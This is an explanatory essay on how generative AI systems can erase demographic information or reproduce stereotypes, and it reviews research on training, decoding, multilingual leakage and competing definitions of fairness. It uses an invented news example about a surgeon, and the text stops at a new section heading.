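# Preserving cultural, gender and racial information in AI outputs without reproducing stereotypes

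## What demographic information is, and how a stereotype differs from it

Generative AI systems, which produce text or images, now write, summarise, translate, edit and illustrate a great deal of material about people. To do this accurately, they often have to convey demographic information, meaning anything in a text or image from which a reader learns a person's or group's gender, race, ethnicity, religion or culture. The systems learn to handle this information from human writing and pictures, which also contain stereotypes and demeaning descriptions of groups. Researchers in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language, have studied these stereotypes for years. They later began to study the opposite fault, in which a system loses facts about people that the reader needed. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Defining Erasure Harms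 for NLP* that work on defining and measuring this loss is recent.

An invented sentence shows both faults on a small scale. Suppose a news article contains this:

> Ngozi Eze, a Nigerian-born surgeon, left the hospital in March because patients kept asking her when they would see "the real doctor".

An AI system summarizing the sentence might write, "A surgeon left the hospital in March because patients kept asking for 'the real doctor'." This is true, but it omits that the surgeon is a woman born in Nigeria. Readers then have little reason to suspect discrimination, and may assume that the surgeon looked young or the patients were confused. This is erasure, the loss of demographic information (or of a group's way of speaking) during generation, editing or filtering.

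Another system might keep the facts but add a trait that the article doesn't support: "Ngozi Eze, a resilient Nigerian-born surgeon, left the hospital in March..." "Resilient" is a stock compliment. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produce 2,700 descriptions of imaginary people, and found "resilient" and "resilience" mainly in those of Black women and other women of colour. Those models are old now, and newer ones may favour other adjectives, but the example illustrates a stereotype, which is a trait or role that a writer or system attaches to a person because of their group, without support from what is known about that person.

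A worse version would read, "Ngozi Eze, a Nigerian-born surgeon, left the hospital in March because patients wanted a real doctor." This keeps the demographic information but drops the quotation marks that attributed "a real doctor" to the patients. The narrator now takes it for granted that Eze was not a real doctor. This is a discriminatory discourse pattern, a recurring way of writing that demeans or sidelines a group.

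A sound version could read: "Nigerian-born surgeon Ngozi Eze left the hospital in March over patients who kept asking her for 'the real doctor'." It keeps the facts and attributes the opinion to the patients. In philosophers' terms, it mentions the patients' words without using them. Software often misses this distinction. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) cites earlier work in which classifiers for toxic comments wrongly flagged people who were only reporting an insult. A crude filter could therefore reject the best of these summaries and pass the one that hides the discrimination.

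### What carries the information, and what it takes to keep it

In the surgeon sentence, the label "Nigerian-born" gives Eze's origin, "her" gives her gender, and the name hints at both. Other texts convey demographic information in other ways, and what a summary, translation or edit has to preserve depends on how the text conveys it.

| Carrier | Example | What preserving it requires |
|---|---|---|
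| Stated label | "Nigerian-born" | The same attribute at the same precision: "Nigerian", "African" and "immigrant" all make different claims |
| Name | "Ngozi Eze" | The name itself, with no ethnic or gender label guessed from it |
| Pronouns and grammatical gender | "her"; Spanish *cirujana*, a woman surgeon | The gender that the source gives, even if the new language marks it on another word, and no invented gender where the source gives none |
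| Dialect and politeness forms | "She be working late", which in African American English means that she habitually does | The meaning of the form and, where a person's voice matters, the form as well |
| Statements about groups | "In this survey, women surgeons reported the question more often than men" | The comparison, along with its scope and its source |

Names need the most care because they only make a person's demographic group more or less likely. In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) studied 500,000 short stories from five language models of 2023. Over 90% of the outputs referred to characters by first name alone, so the researchers used Florida voter records, in which some 27 million people state their own race, to calculate what share of people with each first name belonged to each racial group. "Sarah" was 74.9% white, "Jamal" 73.4% Black and "Maria" 72.3%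 Latine (the gender-neutral form of Latino), while a name like "Joy" could belong to anyone. These shares are good enough for counting across thousands of stories, but they don't justify describing a particular Jamal as "a Black student".

Shieh and colleagues also warn that a country of origin is not a race. "Nigerian-born" gives only a birthplace, so calling Eze "a Black surgeon" in a summary would be a guess, even if it were correct. Grammar can force similar guesses. A Turkish sentence about a surgeon may use *o*, which means both "he" and "she", so an English translator has to find the gender elsewhere in the text or word the sentence without a gendered pronoun.

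### Why missing support is the test for a stereotype

Most definitions of stereotype describe something in people's minds. Walter Lippmann wrote of "pictures in our heads" in 1922, and *A Survey on Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing* (2025) presents his phrase alongside later psychological accounts that describe stereotypes as knowledge, beliefs and expectations about groups. An editor checking a summary can't observe what people think, so they need a test that works on the text.

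Philosophers also disagree about whether stereotyping is wrong by definition. According to Puddifoot (2026), in *Book Review*, Erin Beeghly holds that it is not. On Beeghly's account, to stereotype someone is to judge them by group membership, and whether a given case is wrongful is a separate question with many possible answers. Narrower accounts count a judgement as a stereotype only if it is wrongful. Neither definition helps an editor much. Under the broad one, a clinic that invites women for cervical screening because they are women is stereotyping them. Under the narrow one, an editor has to make a moral judgement before striking out "resilient", and Puddifoot doubts that Beeghly's approach gives people who disagree any means of reaching one. It is easier to ask what supports the trait, because the editor can look in the article for evidence that Eze was resilient, and there is none.

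Praise can fail this test. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) likewise say that positive and neutral statements can be stereotyping, and give the "model minority" myth as a case. For them, to stereotype is essentially to present the members of a group as like one another and unlike everyone else, and to treat a trait as a mark of who truly belongs. Their example is "Gay men are not very masculine", which attaches a trait to every member of the group.

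Even an accurate statistic about a group doesn't justify an assumption about one of its members. If most surgeons in a country are men, a report can say so, but a translator who writes "he" for a surgeon of unstated gender is still assuming that person's gender from a group average.

Bedtime stories are an unusually clean test for stereotypes because the words "my daughter" or "my son" don't indicate what the child likes. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 language models with counterfactual pairs, which are inputs that differ only in a person's group, here the child's gender. Across the 62,711 stories that could be compared, words of agency (roughly, acting and achieving) were 8.5% more frequent in the stories for sons, and words of communion (warmth and closeness) were 6.7% less frequent. The balance between the two differed in the same direction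 in all 15 models that returned enough usable stories, though in one the difference was too small to be sure of. These differences are modest, and more than 98% of the stories for either child contained both kinds of word, so a parent reading one story would find nothing to object to.

### Patterns that need no false sentence

Much of what demeans a group in print would pass a fact-check. In *New(s) Racism*, the linguist Teun van Dijk (2000) describes how the press can demean minorities without using slurs. Reporters quote members of minorities less often and less prominently, and tend to have a white speaker confirm what they say. Articles present minorities as passive unless they do something bad, when they become the active subject of the sentence. Reporters can also presuppose a claim without stating it, as in "The rising crime in the inner city worried the politicians," which treats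 the rise as known. A noun such as "discrimination" lets them omit who discriminated against whom. They also seldom cover some topics, such as the contribution of immigrant workers to the economy.

An article about Eze could accurately quote the hospital's manager and two patients but never quote Eze. Checking each claim will not find this fault, because it lies in the choice of whom to quote.

There is good evidence that one kind of such choices affects readers. In *Officer-Involved*, Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues (2025) examined about 200,000 US television news stories from 2013 to 2019 for wording that hides who did the killing. They looked for the passive voice, the passive with no agent ("a man was killed"), nouns in place of verbs ("officer-involved shooting") and verbs that need no agent ("a man died"). Such wording appeared in 35.6% of stories about killings by police and 28.8%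 of stories about killings by civilians, counting only the civilian cases where the story identified a suspect. The researchers then showed 2,402 people differently worded reports of one police killing. Readers of the vaguer versions held the officer less responsible, especially when the report did not mention that the victim had a weapon. The study compares police with civilians and does not measure racial bias, but it does show that two true sentences about the same event can lead readers to different judgements.

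A stereotype in fiction lies entirely in which characters get which roles, since there are no facts to get wrong. A single story about a Maria who needs help with her homework is unobjectionable. But when Shieh and colleagues asked their five models for classroom stories in which a star student helps a struggling one, the models named the struggling student "Maria" 13,580 times and the star "Maria" 364 times. They named the star "Sarah" 10,925 times and the struggling student "Sarah" 5,939 times.

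### Faithful to the source, to the world or to the person

Accuracy can mean source fidelity or factual fidelity. A summary, translation or edit has source fidelity if it agrees with the text it was made from, and any output has factual fidelity if it agrees with the facts about the world, including real differences between groups. The technical literature usually calls these faithfulness and factuality, as *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) does.

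A statement in a summary can be true even if the source does not support it. Suppose the summary of the article about Eze included a correct sentence on how often women surgeons hear the same question. *HALoGEN* (2025), a test of invented content in AI output, would count that sentence as an error because it is not supported by the article. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) objects that human writers add such context on purpose, and reserves the word "hallucination" for claims that no credible source can confirm. The choice of rule changes the results. On SciNews, one of the document sets in the 2026 paper, human summaries scored below the average of five models when the source was the only reference, but their scores recovered when outside knowledge also counted.

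Omission is harder to judge, because every summary omits things. Liu and colleagues offer a way to identify the harmful omissions. The analyst first decides what the output should reflect. For a summary, this is normally just the source, so leaving out a nationality that the article never gave is not erasure. The analyst then proposes a better alternative and gives a reason for calling it better, such as an established habit of playing down a certain kind of wrong. The actual output erases information if it gives that information less weight than the alternative does, whether by deleting it, adding something false or emphasizing something else more heavily. By this standard, the summary that dropped Eze's gender and origin is erasure because it concealed why she left, but a staffing notice reading "surgical post vacant since March" is not.

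A summary can also be faithful to a third thing, how people describe themselves. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists denying people the opportunity to identify themselves as a harm in its own right. Faithfulness to self-description can conflict with faithfulness to the source, as in a case that Liu and colleagues take from media research. Newspapers labelled the Olympic diver Tom Daley gay when, on the researchers' reading of his public statements at the time, he was bisexual. A summary that repeats "gay" is faithful to the article but contradicts Daley's description of himself, and changing the word to "bisexual" does the opposite. If the summary mentioned his Olympic career and the article had not, that detail would be correct about the world but unfaithful to the source.

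A person's own account is nearly all the evidence of their sexual orientation, so an accurate description seldom differs from the one they give. A description of someone's origin can be accurate and still differ from their own. For example, Eze might call herself British, and "Nigerian-born" would still be true.

### Where a designer can act

A language model is a mathematical function that takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. If "resilient" is more probable after "Ngozi Eze, a" than after "John Smith, a", the stereotype enters the answer when the program picks that word,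 and no step in the basic process checks the word against the article.

The easiest place to intervene is the instruction, the text that a designer or user gives the model. It might tell the model to keep every stated attribute and to say who holds each opinion. An instruction changes how likely an output is but cannot guarantee it. Image generators have used a diversity instruction, text added to a prompt so that the system shows people of varied gender or race. Such efforts became notorious in 2024, when Google's Gemini produced historically false pictures.

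Developers can change a model's weights by selecting different training data, training the model further on chosen examples or on ratings of its answers, or editing particular weights directly. Changing the weights affects every later output, including those where the old behaviour was right.

The program usually picks tokens with some randomness, so one request can produce many different texts. A designer could generate ten summaries of the Eze article, score each against the original and keep the best. *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (Hao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes something similar for images. Its measure of diversity, one of several competing meanings of fairness, rises as the people shown are spread more evenly across groups. If a batch scores below a set minimum, the system generates images again.

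The last stage, post-processing, covers any check, filter or rewrite after the model has produced its output. Hao and colleagues favour filters because they are quicker to put in place than retraining, but warn that automated moderation can penalise material about marginalised groups more than other material. Part of the difficulty is that a filter needs the article as well as the finished summary to determine whether "Nigerian-born" came from the article or from the model, or whether "the real doctor" was the patients' phrase.

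## Why systems that reproduce language faithfully repeat discriminatory patterns

A language model learns its probabilities from a corpus, the large collection of text its developers train it on. A training program gives the model the start of a passage, adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable, and repeats this across the whole corpus. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties.

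Suppose the corpus contains many sentences that begin "The surgeon said that", of which 70% continue with "he" and 30% with "she". If the model gives "he" the probability *q* and "she" the rest, its average penalty is

−0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*)

The best possible predictor reproduces the proportions in its corpus, whatever they are. Suppose one of two pronouns appears 70% of the time in a given context, and a model gives it probability *q*. The model's average log loss is smallest at *q* = 0.7, where it is 0.61. A model that gave the two pronouns equal chances would average 0.69, and further training on the same corpus would push the first pronoun's probability towards 70%.

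Those proportions reflect people's choices about whom to write about, whom to quote and which details to mention. If reporters tend to have a white speaker confirm what a member of a minority says, as van Dijk found, then a model that predicts news articles well will also make that arrangement more probable. Omissions follow patterns too. Linguists call a group "unmarked" when writers treat it as the default and don't name it. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work showing that US texts typically leave a white person's race unstated but often label other people's. A model that fits such texts closely will tend to do the same.

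### Facts and stereotypes look alike in the data

In English text, "midwife" occurs near "she" far more often than chance would predict, and most midwives are women. "Jewish" may also occur near "banker" more often than chance, partly because antisemitic writers have put the two together for centuries. A language model trained on this text learns both as correlations between words. Learning either one reduces its prediction error, which is calculated without regard to where the correlation came from. Some researchers try to separate factual from stereotypical gender information inside a trained model, but ordinary training doesn't make this distinction.

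*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) collected about 650,000 short stories in ten languages from 23 recent models. Each prompt specified one attribute of the main character, such as a low income, and one of 36 situations, such as a job interview, and the model invented the rest. Three other models then read each story and recorded 19 attributes of the character, including gender, religion, schooling and job.

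The researchers looked for pairs of attributes that occurred together unusually often. They measured this with lift, which is the share of characters with attribute A who also have attribute B, divided by the share of all characters who have B. If 5% of all characters were Jewish but 15% of the rich ones were, the lift would be 3. They kept the 1,580 statistically significant pairs with a lift of at least 2.

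Some of these associations were harmless, such as children being students and farm workers living in the country, but others were harmful. Le Jeune and colleagues report that in 12 of the 23 models, characters with jobs in business, finance or law were disproportionately Jewish, with a lift of 8.8. All 23 models associated non-binary characters with the arts. Lift does not measure harm, so the researchers asked 247 people in the UK which associations reinforced a harmful stereotype. Based on these ratings, each model produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations and roughly 200 benign ones.

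Larger and more capable models did no better, even though such models can score well on bias tests. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.7% on BBQ, a widely used question-answering test that measures whether a model relies on a stereotype the question sets up. A story prompt contains no question about stereotypes, and the model fills in the character's religion and schooling with whatever its training makes probable. Telling the models to avoid stereotypical depictions tended to reduce the harmful associations, but encouraging diverse and inclusive characters did not.

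A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. Le Jeune and colleagues take this as a sign of shared training data and similar later training, which is plausible, but they did not examine the training data. Their counts also depend on the panel, which was 90% white and probably missed stereotypes familiar only in other countries. An association can be harmful even when it is accurate. For example, the panel objected to the link between low income and little schooling, which exists in real populations, because stories that keep repeating it can reinforce contempt for the poor.

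### Roles, adjectives and flattery

Older studies looked more closely at what the characters do and how the models describe them. In the workplace stories that Shieh and colleagues collected from 2023 models, the name Priya appeared 490 times as the person who needs help and never as the person who gives it. In one Claude 2.0 story, written for a prompt about a foreign language class, a star student called John tutors Maria, a struggling classmate who has just moved from Mexico. The class is Spanish, which the story calls "her native language" before John begins to help her. A plausible explanation is that each detail was probable given the words before it (a struggling student called Maria, a Maria from Mexico, a language class in Spanish), and nothing required the details to make sense together.

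Cheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 describe people of different races and genders, then looked for words that distinguished each group's descriptions from those of white people and of men, the two unmarked groups. The distinguishing words included "petite" and "delicate" for Asian women, and "vibrant" and "curvy" for Latina women. Descriptions of Middle Eastern people focused on religion and headscarves, while the words typical of white people were mostly plain ones such as "blue", "fair" and "blonde". Even after the researchers deleted pronouns and all explicit mentions of race or gender, a simple classifier could identify the group in a GPT-4 description 96% of the time.

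Hardly any of these words are insults, so the output is not a plain copy of human writing. Cheng and colleagues used a list of stereotypes about Black people to compare the generated descriptions with ones that people had written for the same kind of prompt. The generated descriptions contained more words from the list, but only ones that sound like compliments, such as "tall" and "athletic". Words like "lazy" and "criminal" never appeared. A later stage of training, in which developers train chat models on people's ratings of their answers, may help explain this. In a published rating guide, OpenAI asked raters whether an answer "denigrates a protected class". Praise does not denigrate, so raters using such a guide could let flattering stereotypes through. Cheng and colleagues offer this only as a possibility, since OpenAI had not disclosed how it trained the models they tested.

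*A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared generated descriptions with what people say about themselves. The researchers put six questions, such as "Please describe your average day", to 126 Americans and had three models from 2024 answer the same questions as imaginary people. Participants of every racial group wrote mostly about people, work and daily life. The models gave Hispanic characters "heritage" and an "abuela" (grandmother), and Black characters "resilience", even when the prompt also supplied a job and a relationship status. When the prompt gave only race, the models' answers also varied more for white characters. On a measure of how much texts differ in meaning, white characters scored 1.68 and Asian characters 1.11, while every human group scored between 1.86 and 1.97.

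The comparison is slightly uneven because the prompts told the models which race to portray, while the survey avoided drawing people's attention to their own race. We would therefore expect the models to talk about race somewhat more. But the prompts for white characters also named a race, and those characters talked about hiking and their home towns.

Language models don't seem to pick up every human habit of stereotyping. Psychologists have found that people use more abstract language for behaviour that fits a stereotype and more concrete language for behaviour that doesn't. *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias* (Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli, 2025) looked for this difference in short texts by six open models about, for example, a German who is always on time, a German who is not, and a German who hates mice. The texts were about equally abstract in all three cases. Telling the models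 to write as one of eleven personas, such as a conservative or a baby boomer, made little difference. The paper regards the generic style as stereotyped in itself. But the models may equally write this way about everyone, in which case the human habit was either not carried over in training or too subtle for the word lists used to measure it.

### Stereotypes in more than one language

Most large models learn from text in many languages, and the text in each language associates groups of people with different roles and traits. Le Jeune and colleagues found that about half of the harmful associations a model produced appeared in at most two of the ten languages. When prompted in English, the model linked Latin American immigrants with little education. It linked rural life with illiteracy almost only in languages that the researchers connect with developing countries. French, Italian and Dutch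 shared many harmful associations, although Dutch is not a Romance language, so the overlap seems to reflect culture more than grammar. A few associations, such as the one between women and administrative work, appeared in all ten languages.

Stereotypes can also cross from one language to another, because a multilingual model uses the same weights for every language. In *Multilingual Large Language Models Leak Human Stereotypes across Language Boundaries*, Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues (2025) surveyed people from the United States, Russia, China and India about how their societies see 30 groups. They tested whether the views from one country helped predict a model's associations in another country's language. The Chinese respondents saw immigrants quite favourably, for instance, but GPT-3.5 in Chinese linked immigrants with being threatening and dishonest, as the Russian and American respondents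 did. In English, it described soldiers of the VDV, Russia's airborne force, as confident and threatening, in line with Russian opinion, although none of the 34 American respondents had picked the VDV as a group they knew.

These crossings were real but weak. A model trained only on the language in question predicted the associations better than any foreign opinion did. Cao and colleagues could not retrain GPT-3.5 without one of its languages, so they can't show that the Russian text caused the English association. The models they tested are also old by now. Still, the two studies together suggest that most stereotypes are specific to the language of the prompt, while some carry over from other languages. A developer who tests only in English will miss many stereotypes of both kinds.

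### How picking words can sharpen a tendency

If the program picks each word at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, a model that gives "he" a probability of 70% will write "he" about 70% of the time. Many systems use a setting called temperature, *T*, to make the choice more or less random. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the surgeon example, the odds of "he" against "she" are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares these odds to get 5.44, so "he" appears 84% of the time. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely word, "he" appears every time.

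| Share of "he" in the corpus | *T* = 1 | *T* = 0.7 | *T* = 0.5 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 57% | 60% | 100% |
| 70% | 70% | 77% | 84% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 96% | 99% | 100% |

Greedy decoding is the usual choice for tasks that depend on facts, according to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026). A designer who wants accurate text may therefore choose greedy decoding, which makes the less common pronoun disappear.

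The table describes one choice between two words by a perfect copy of the corpus. Real systems are more complicated, and the evidence on temperature is mixed. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022) found much higher bias scores under greedy decoding in GPT-2, an early model. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) found that the link between pronouns and cultural stereotypes weakened in one condition as the temperature rose from 0.3 to 0.7, as the arithmetic predicts. But *Computer says 'no'* (2023), an audit of ChatGPT, found that temperature had no significant effect on its ethnic bias.

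In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen2.5-7B write stories about people in 60 occupations. Switching from ordinary sampling to greedy decoding raised the share of women only from 78.6% to 81.7%. An average like this can hide larger changes, because that share could fall in male-leaning jobs while rising in the others.

Che and colleagues focused mainly on diffusion language models, a newer type that starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps. LLaDA, one such model, proposes a word for every blank and keeps the proposals with the highest probabilities. If it proposes "she" where "he" is more likely, it will often discard the word and try again later. This multiplies the odds of the more likely option by about 2.3, which would reduce the other option's probability from 40% to 22%. Because the model keeps the most probable words first, the words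 it settles before it reaches a pronoun also tend to make a man more probable.

A model's output can contradict its probabilities. LLaDA gave a 66% probability to a story's manager being a woman, but its default procedure wrote a woman in only 21% of the stories. An auditor who looked only at the stories would conclude that the weights caused the imbalance. Raising the temperature hardly helped. Choosing the character's gender at random before writing anything else brought the share of women within 1.4 percentage points of an even split, without changing the weights.

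### When generated text becomes the source

Some of the text that models write ends up in the training corpora of later models, which can compound the sharpening. If a developer trained a new model only on text that an old one had written at a temperature of 0.5, the 70% share would rise to 84% in the new corpus. At the same temperature, the share would reach 97% in the new model's text and 99.9% in its successor's. At a temperature of 1, the share could drift by chance but would not tend to rise. Real corpora still contain much human writing, which keeps the proportions closer to their original values.

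In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues fed the output of Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, back to it as new prompts for three rounds. One measure of gender bias compared each text with typically male and typically female examples. It rose from 0.080 to 0.109 when the first prompts had little bias, and fell from 0.273 to 0.203 when they had a lot. The researchers conclude that the model pulls text towards its own level of bias. Their other measure, a count of stereotyped pairings of pronoun and job, fits this conclusion less well, because it rose from 0.200 to 0.342 with the low-bias prompts but stayed at about 0.54 with the high-bias ones. The model's weights never changed, so the experiment does not show what repeated retraining would do.

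### Does the output only mirror society?

A model that writes about male surgeons may partly reflect a country where most surgeons are men, so blaming the model can seem unfair. Che and colleagues compared the probability that two diffusion models gave to a female character with the real share of women in each of 60 US occupations, and found correlations of 0.80 and 0.76. The models rank jobs from most male to most female much as the labour market does. To reflect the labour market accurately, they would also have to match the actual share of women in each job.

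van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, tested this with more than 1.5 million profiles of imaginary US workers in 41 occupations. The profiles came from GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, and the researchers compared them with official labour statistics for 2023. For each group they fitted a curve that relates its share in the profiles to its real share, and read two quantities from it. The first is shift, which shows whether the group appears too often or too rarely across all jobs. The second is the slope. A slope of 1 means that the differences between jobs are as large as in reality, and a steeper one means that the model exaggerates them. A true mirror would have no shift and a slope of 1.

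The models failed on both counts. White workers appeared 31 percentage points less often than in the labour statistics and Black workers 9 points less, while Hispanic workers appeared 17 points more often and Asian workers 12 points more. The models also exaggerated the differences between jobs, making nearly all housekeepers Hispanic, and mostly gave each occupation a single sex. This resembles the last column of the table above, even though the researchers left the temperature at each provider's default. Much of the sharpening may therefore have already been in the probabilities, perhaps because of the later training on people's ratings, but the study cannot show where it arose.

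The shift doesn't always run in the same direction. In the 2023 stories of Shieh and colleagues, white characters made up 71% to 84% of the characters when the prompt set up no difference in power, about 1.3 times their share of the US population. Middle Eastern and North African names appeared in workplace stories at about a fifth of the expected rate. The two studies measured race differently, one from first names and the other from a field in which the model had to state an ethnicity. A model that has to fill in such a field may well produce more variety than one that only picks a name, but neither set of results matches the population.

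Gender shows the same instability. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) found that in generated stories about 106 occupations, women made up more than 80% of the characters in 35 occupations and men in only 5. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) describes an earlier study in which ChatGPT over-represented women even in some jobs that men dominate, and suggests that efforts to avoid bias may be the reason. Le Jeune and colleagues found that, among the newer models in StereoTales, about 60% of GPT-5.4's characters were women and about 60% of GPT-5 Mini's were men. OpenAI makes both models, so the difference must come from how it built and trained them.

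Correcting the overall gender balance in a system's output does not correct exaggerated gender differences between jobs. If a system wrote only female nurses and only male engineers, in equal numbers, half of its characters would be women, and an auditor who checked only the overall average would find nothing wrong. To see the exaggeration, the auditor has to compare the output with real figures for each job.

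## Choosing what to be faithful to and what counts as fair

Anyone who compares a system's fictional surgeons with labour statistics assumes that the two should match. A designer could reasonably want something else, such as equal numbers of women and men. A test built for one goal will fail a system built for another, so the designer has to choose the goal before the method. Four goals have serious defenders.

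### The rival goals

Formal equality is the rule that changing a person's group should never change the output. It is simple to test because a tester can write a counterfactual pair, run both versions and compare the answers without deciding which groups differ in what respects. Its defenders also value it as a guard against arbitrary treatment, because nobody at the company decides when a person's race or gender should count.

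In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) asked 20 models to choose between a man and a woman based on AI-written documents, such as mortgage applications or managers' reports, and presented every pair twice with the genders swapped. The models picked the woman 56.4% of the time when being chosen was a benefit and 48.7% of the time when it was a harm, such as eviction. When being chosen was a benefit, they also picked whoever came first in the prompt 57.2% of the time, which is unfair under any theory of fairness.

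Difference awareness means recognising a group difference where the facts or a stated value call for it. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that a system which ignores groups will get many things wrong. Some differences are matters of fact, such as the US military draft applying only to men. Others come from legal rules. A US shop that bans headwear for staff may turn away an applicant's baseball cap, but it generally has to accommodate a hijab. A third ground is redress, the idea that fairness to a group that has suffered discrimination can require more than equal treatment from now on. They cite the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, so applying his principle to a chatbot's answers requires further argument.

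Wang and colleagues pair difference awareness with contextual awareness, which means drawing a distinction between groups only when the case calls for one. Stanford HAI's *AI's Fairness Problem* (2025), a short article by the same researchers, gives an example from résumé screening. Membership of "Women in STEM" means something different to an employer from membership of "Men in STEM", but women's tennis and men's tennis should count the same.

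The article also reports that Gemini suggested Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China, and that Claude wrongly said military fitness requirements were the same for men and women. Screenshots in the paper show that the researchers had told both systems not to rely on stereotypes, a detail missing from the article. These are still errors, but they show how the systems respond when asked to avoid stereotypes, which is a narrower finding than the article suggests.

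Diverse representation applies when a prompt leaves identity open. A picture of a surgeon has to show a particular person, and if the system always draws a white man, millions of users will see the same default. When Google explained Gemini's historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, it defended the original aim by saying that its users live all over the world and that someone who asks for football players may want to see a range of people. But diversity needs a target, which could be equal shares for every group or each group's share of a country's population, the world's population or the profession shown. These targets can differ widely.

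The last goal is to call people what they call themselves. The American Psychological Association's style guide, which many researchers follow, tells writers to do this. The reasoning is that people usually know their own identity best and have to live with the labels others give them. This goal can conflict with a well-meant house style. A Pew Research Center survey published in 2020 found that only 3% of Hispanic adults in the United States used "Latinx" for themselves, so a system that applied the word to all of them would override almost everyone's choice.

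### Descriptive, normative and correlation questions

Much of the disagreement between formal equality and difference awareness depends on the kind of question the system is answering. Wang and colleagues distinguish three kinds.

A descriptive question is about the world as it is. One example is whether white or Black workers were overrepresented among US social and human service assistants in 2020. Labour statistics show that Black workers were, so a model that answers "neither" in order to be fair is wrong.

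A normative question is about what should happen, so its answer depends on a value. For example, a costume party offers a cash prize, and the model must choose whether a Lakota guest or a white American guest should avoid wearing a war bonnet. The intended answer is the white American, which assumes that it is harmful for members of a dominant culture to profit from a subordinated one.

A correlation question leaves open whether the output should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. The standard example is an unfinished sentence such as "The woman worked as". No completion is correct until somebody decides what the completions are for. Most requests for stories and pictures leave this open too, so the mismatches between generated stories and labour statistics don't by themselves prove a fault.

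Each kind of question has its own remedy. For factual questions, a system can look up the answer. For normative questions, a designer can state the value in the instructions. For correlation questions, Wang and colleagues favour letting the user choose, as Google Translate does when it offers both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor" for the Turkish *o bir doktor*.

Questions classed as descriptive can still involve value judgments. Wang and colleagues class their questions about asylum as descriptive, including one on whether Catholics or Protestants in Mexico could more reasonably have sought asylum in the United States in 2014. They answer it using a dataset that rates 36 forms of government discrimination from 0 to 2, and a group qualifies if at least two forms have the top rating. The ratings are data, but the researchers chose the threshold, and an immigration judge would not apply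 it. Descriptive answers also need a date. The legal questions reflect US law at the end of 2024, and the army has since introduced a single fitness standard for men and women in combat jobs.

Wang and colleagues also reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models that they had collected by July 2024. Developers use these standard tests to compare systems. They report that 32 of the benchmarks assume equal treatment, so a model that ignored group differences could get a perfect score. (Their list counts two benchmarks twice because each has two parts that assume equal treatment, so the stricter figure is 30 of 37.) More than half of the entries in the list were correlation tests. Only three entries both required a model to recognise differences and made clear whether they were testing facts or values, and none of those three tested facts.

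They suggest several reasons for the pattern. Swapping a group and checking for a change is easy to automate, and the tester doesn't need to study history or social context. American law has also moved towards equal treatment, notably in the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions. A high fairness score is therefore weak evidence that a model gets real differences right. Two models with nearly perfect scores on older tests rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new one.

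### Whose values count as correct

One objection to a normative benchmark is that it grades political views. Wang and colleagues state their values openly, and their questions on affirmative action assume that such action is necessary to correct for past discrimination in employment. If a job pays more than 1.25 times the median wage and a minority's share of it is less than three-quarters of that group's share of the workforce, the correct answer is that there should be a greater effort to increase the group's representation. "No additional effort is needed" is correct only for jobs that pay less than 0.85 times the median and in which neither group is especially underrepresented. A model that opposed all such efforts on principle would get every question about the better-paid jobs wrong.

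The premise rests partly on research in which people who saw no need for affirmative action also tended to score higher on prejudice. This correlation can't show that their view is mistaken, since people can hold a sound view for bad reasons. Another question is whether a Hindu or a Christian with similar experience should give a well-paid talk about their personal experience of the religious side of yoga. The intended answer is the Hindu, but a defender of formal equality would object that this is choosing a speaker by religion.

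Wang and colleagues advise users of the benchmark to pick the parts whose values they share, and generally not to average scores across parts. This is good advice for testing, but it helps less with a public chatbot, which has to respond to users who disagree about those values.

Rozado's report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, describes the same dispute from a different starting point. It contrasts individual fairness, which treats people alike whatever their group, with group fairness, which may treat them differently to make outcomes more equal. Even a summary of this contrast is hard to word neutrally. Rozado writes of correcting for "alleged structural disadvantages", while Wang and colleagues write of historical discrimination.

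His recommendations are less one-sided than that phrase suggests. He advises organisations to hide gender and ethnicity from the model where possible, along with names that reveal them, and then to monitor results by group for any remaining disparity. He also wants designers to say openly which kind of fairness they have chosen.

That advice suits a lender, who does not need to know an applicant's gender. But hiding gender and origin from a system that summarises the article about Ngozi Eze would produce the same summary that concealed why she left. Formal equality is therefore a much better standard for systems that make decisions about people than for systems that describe them.

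### Can a true generalisation wrong someone?

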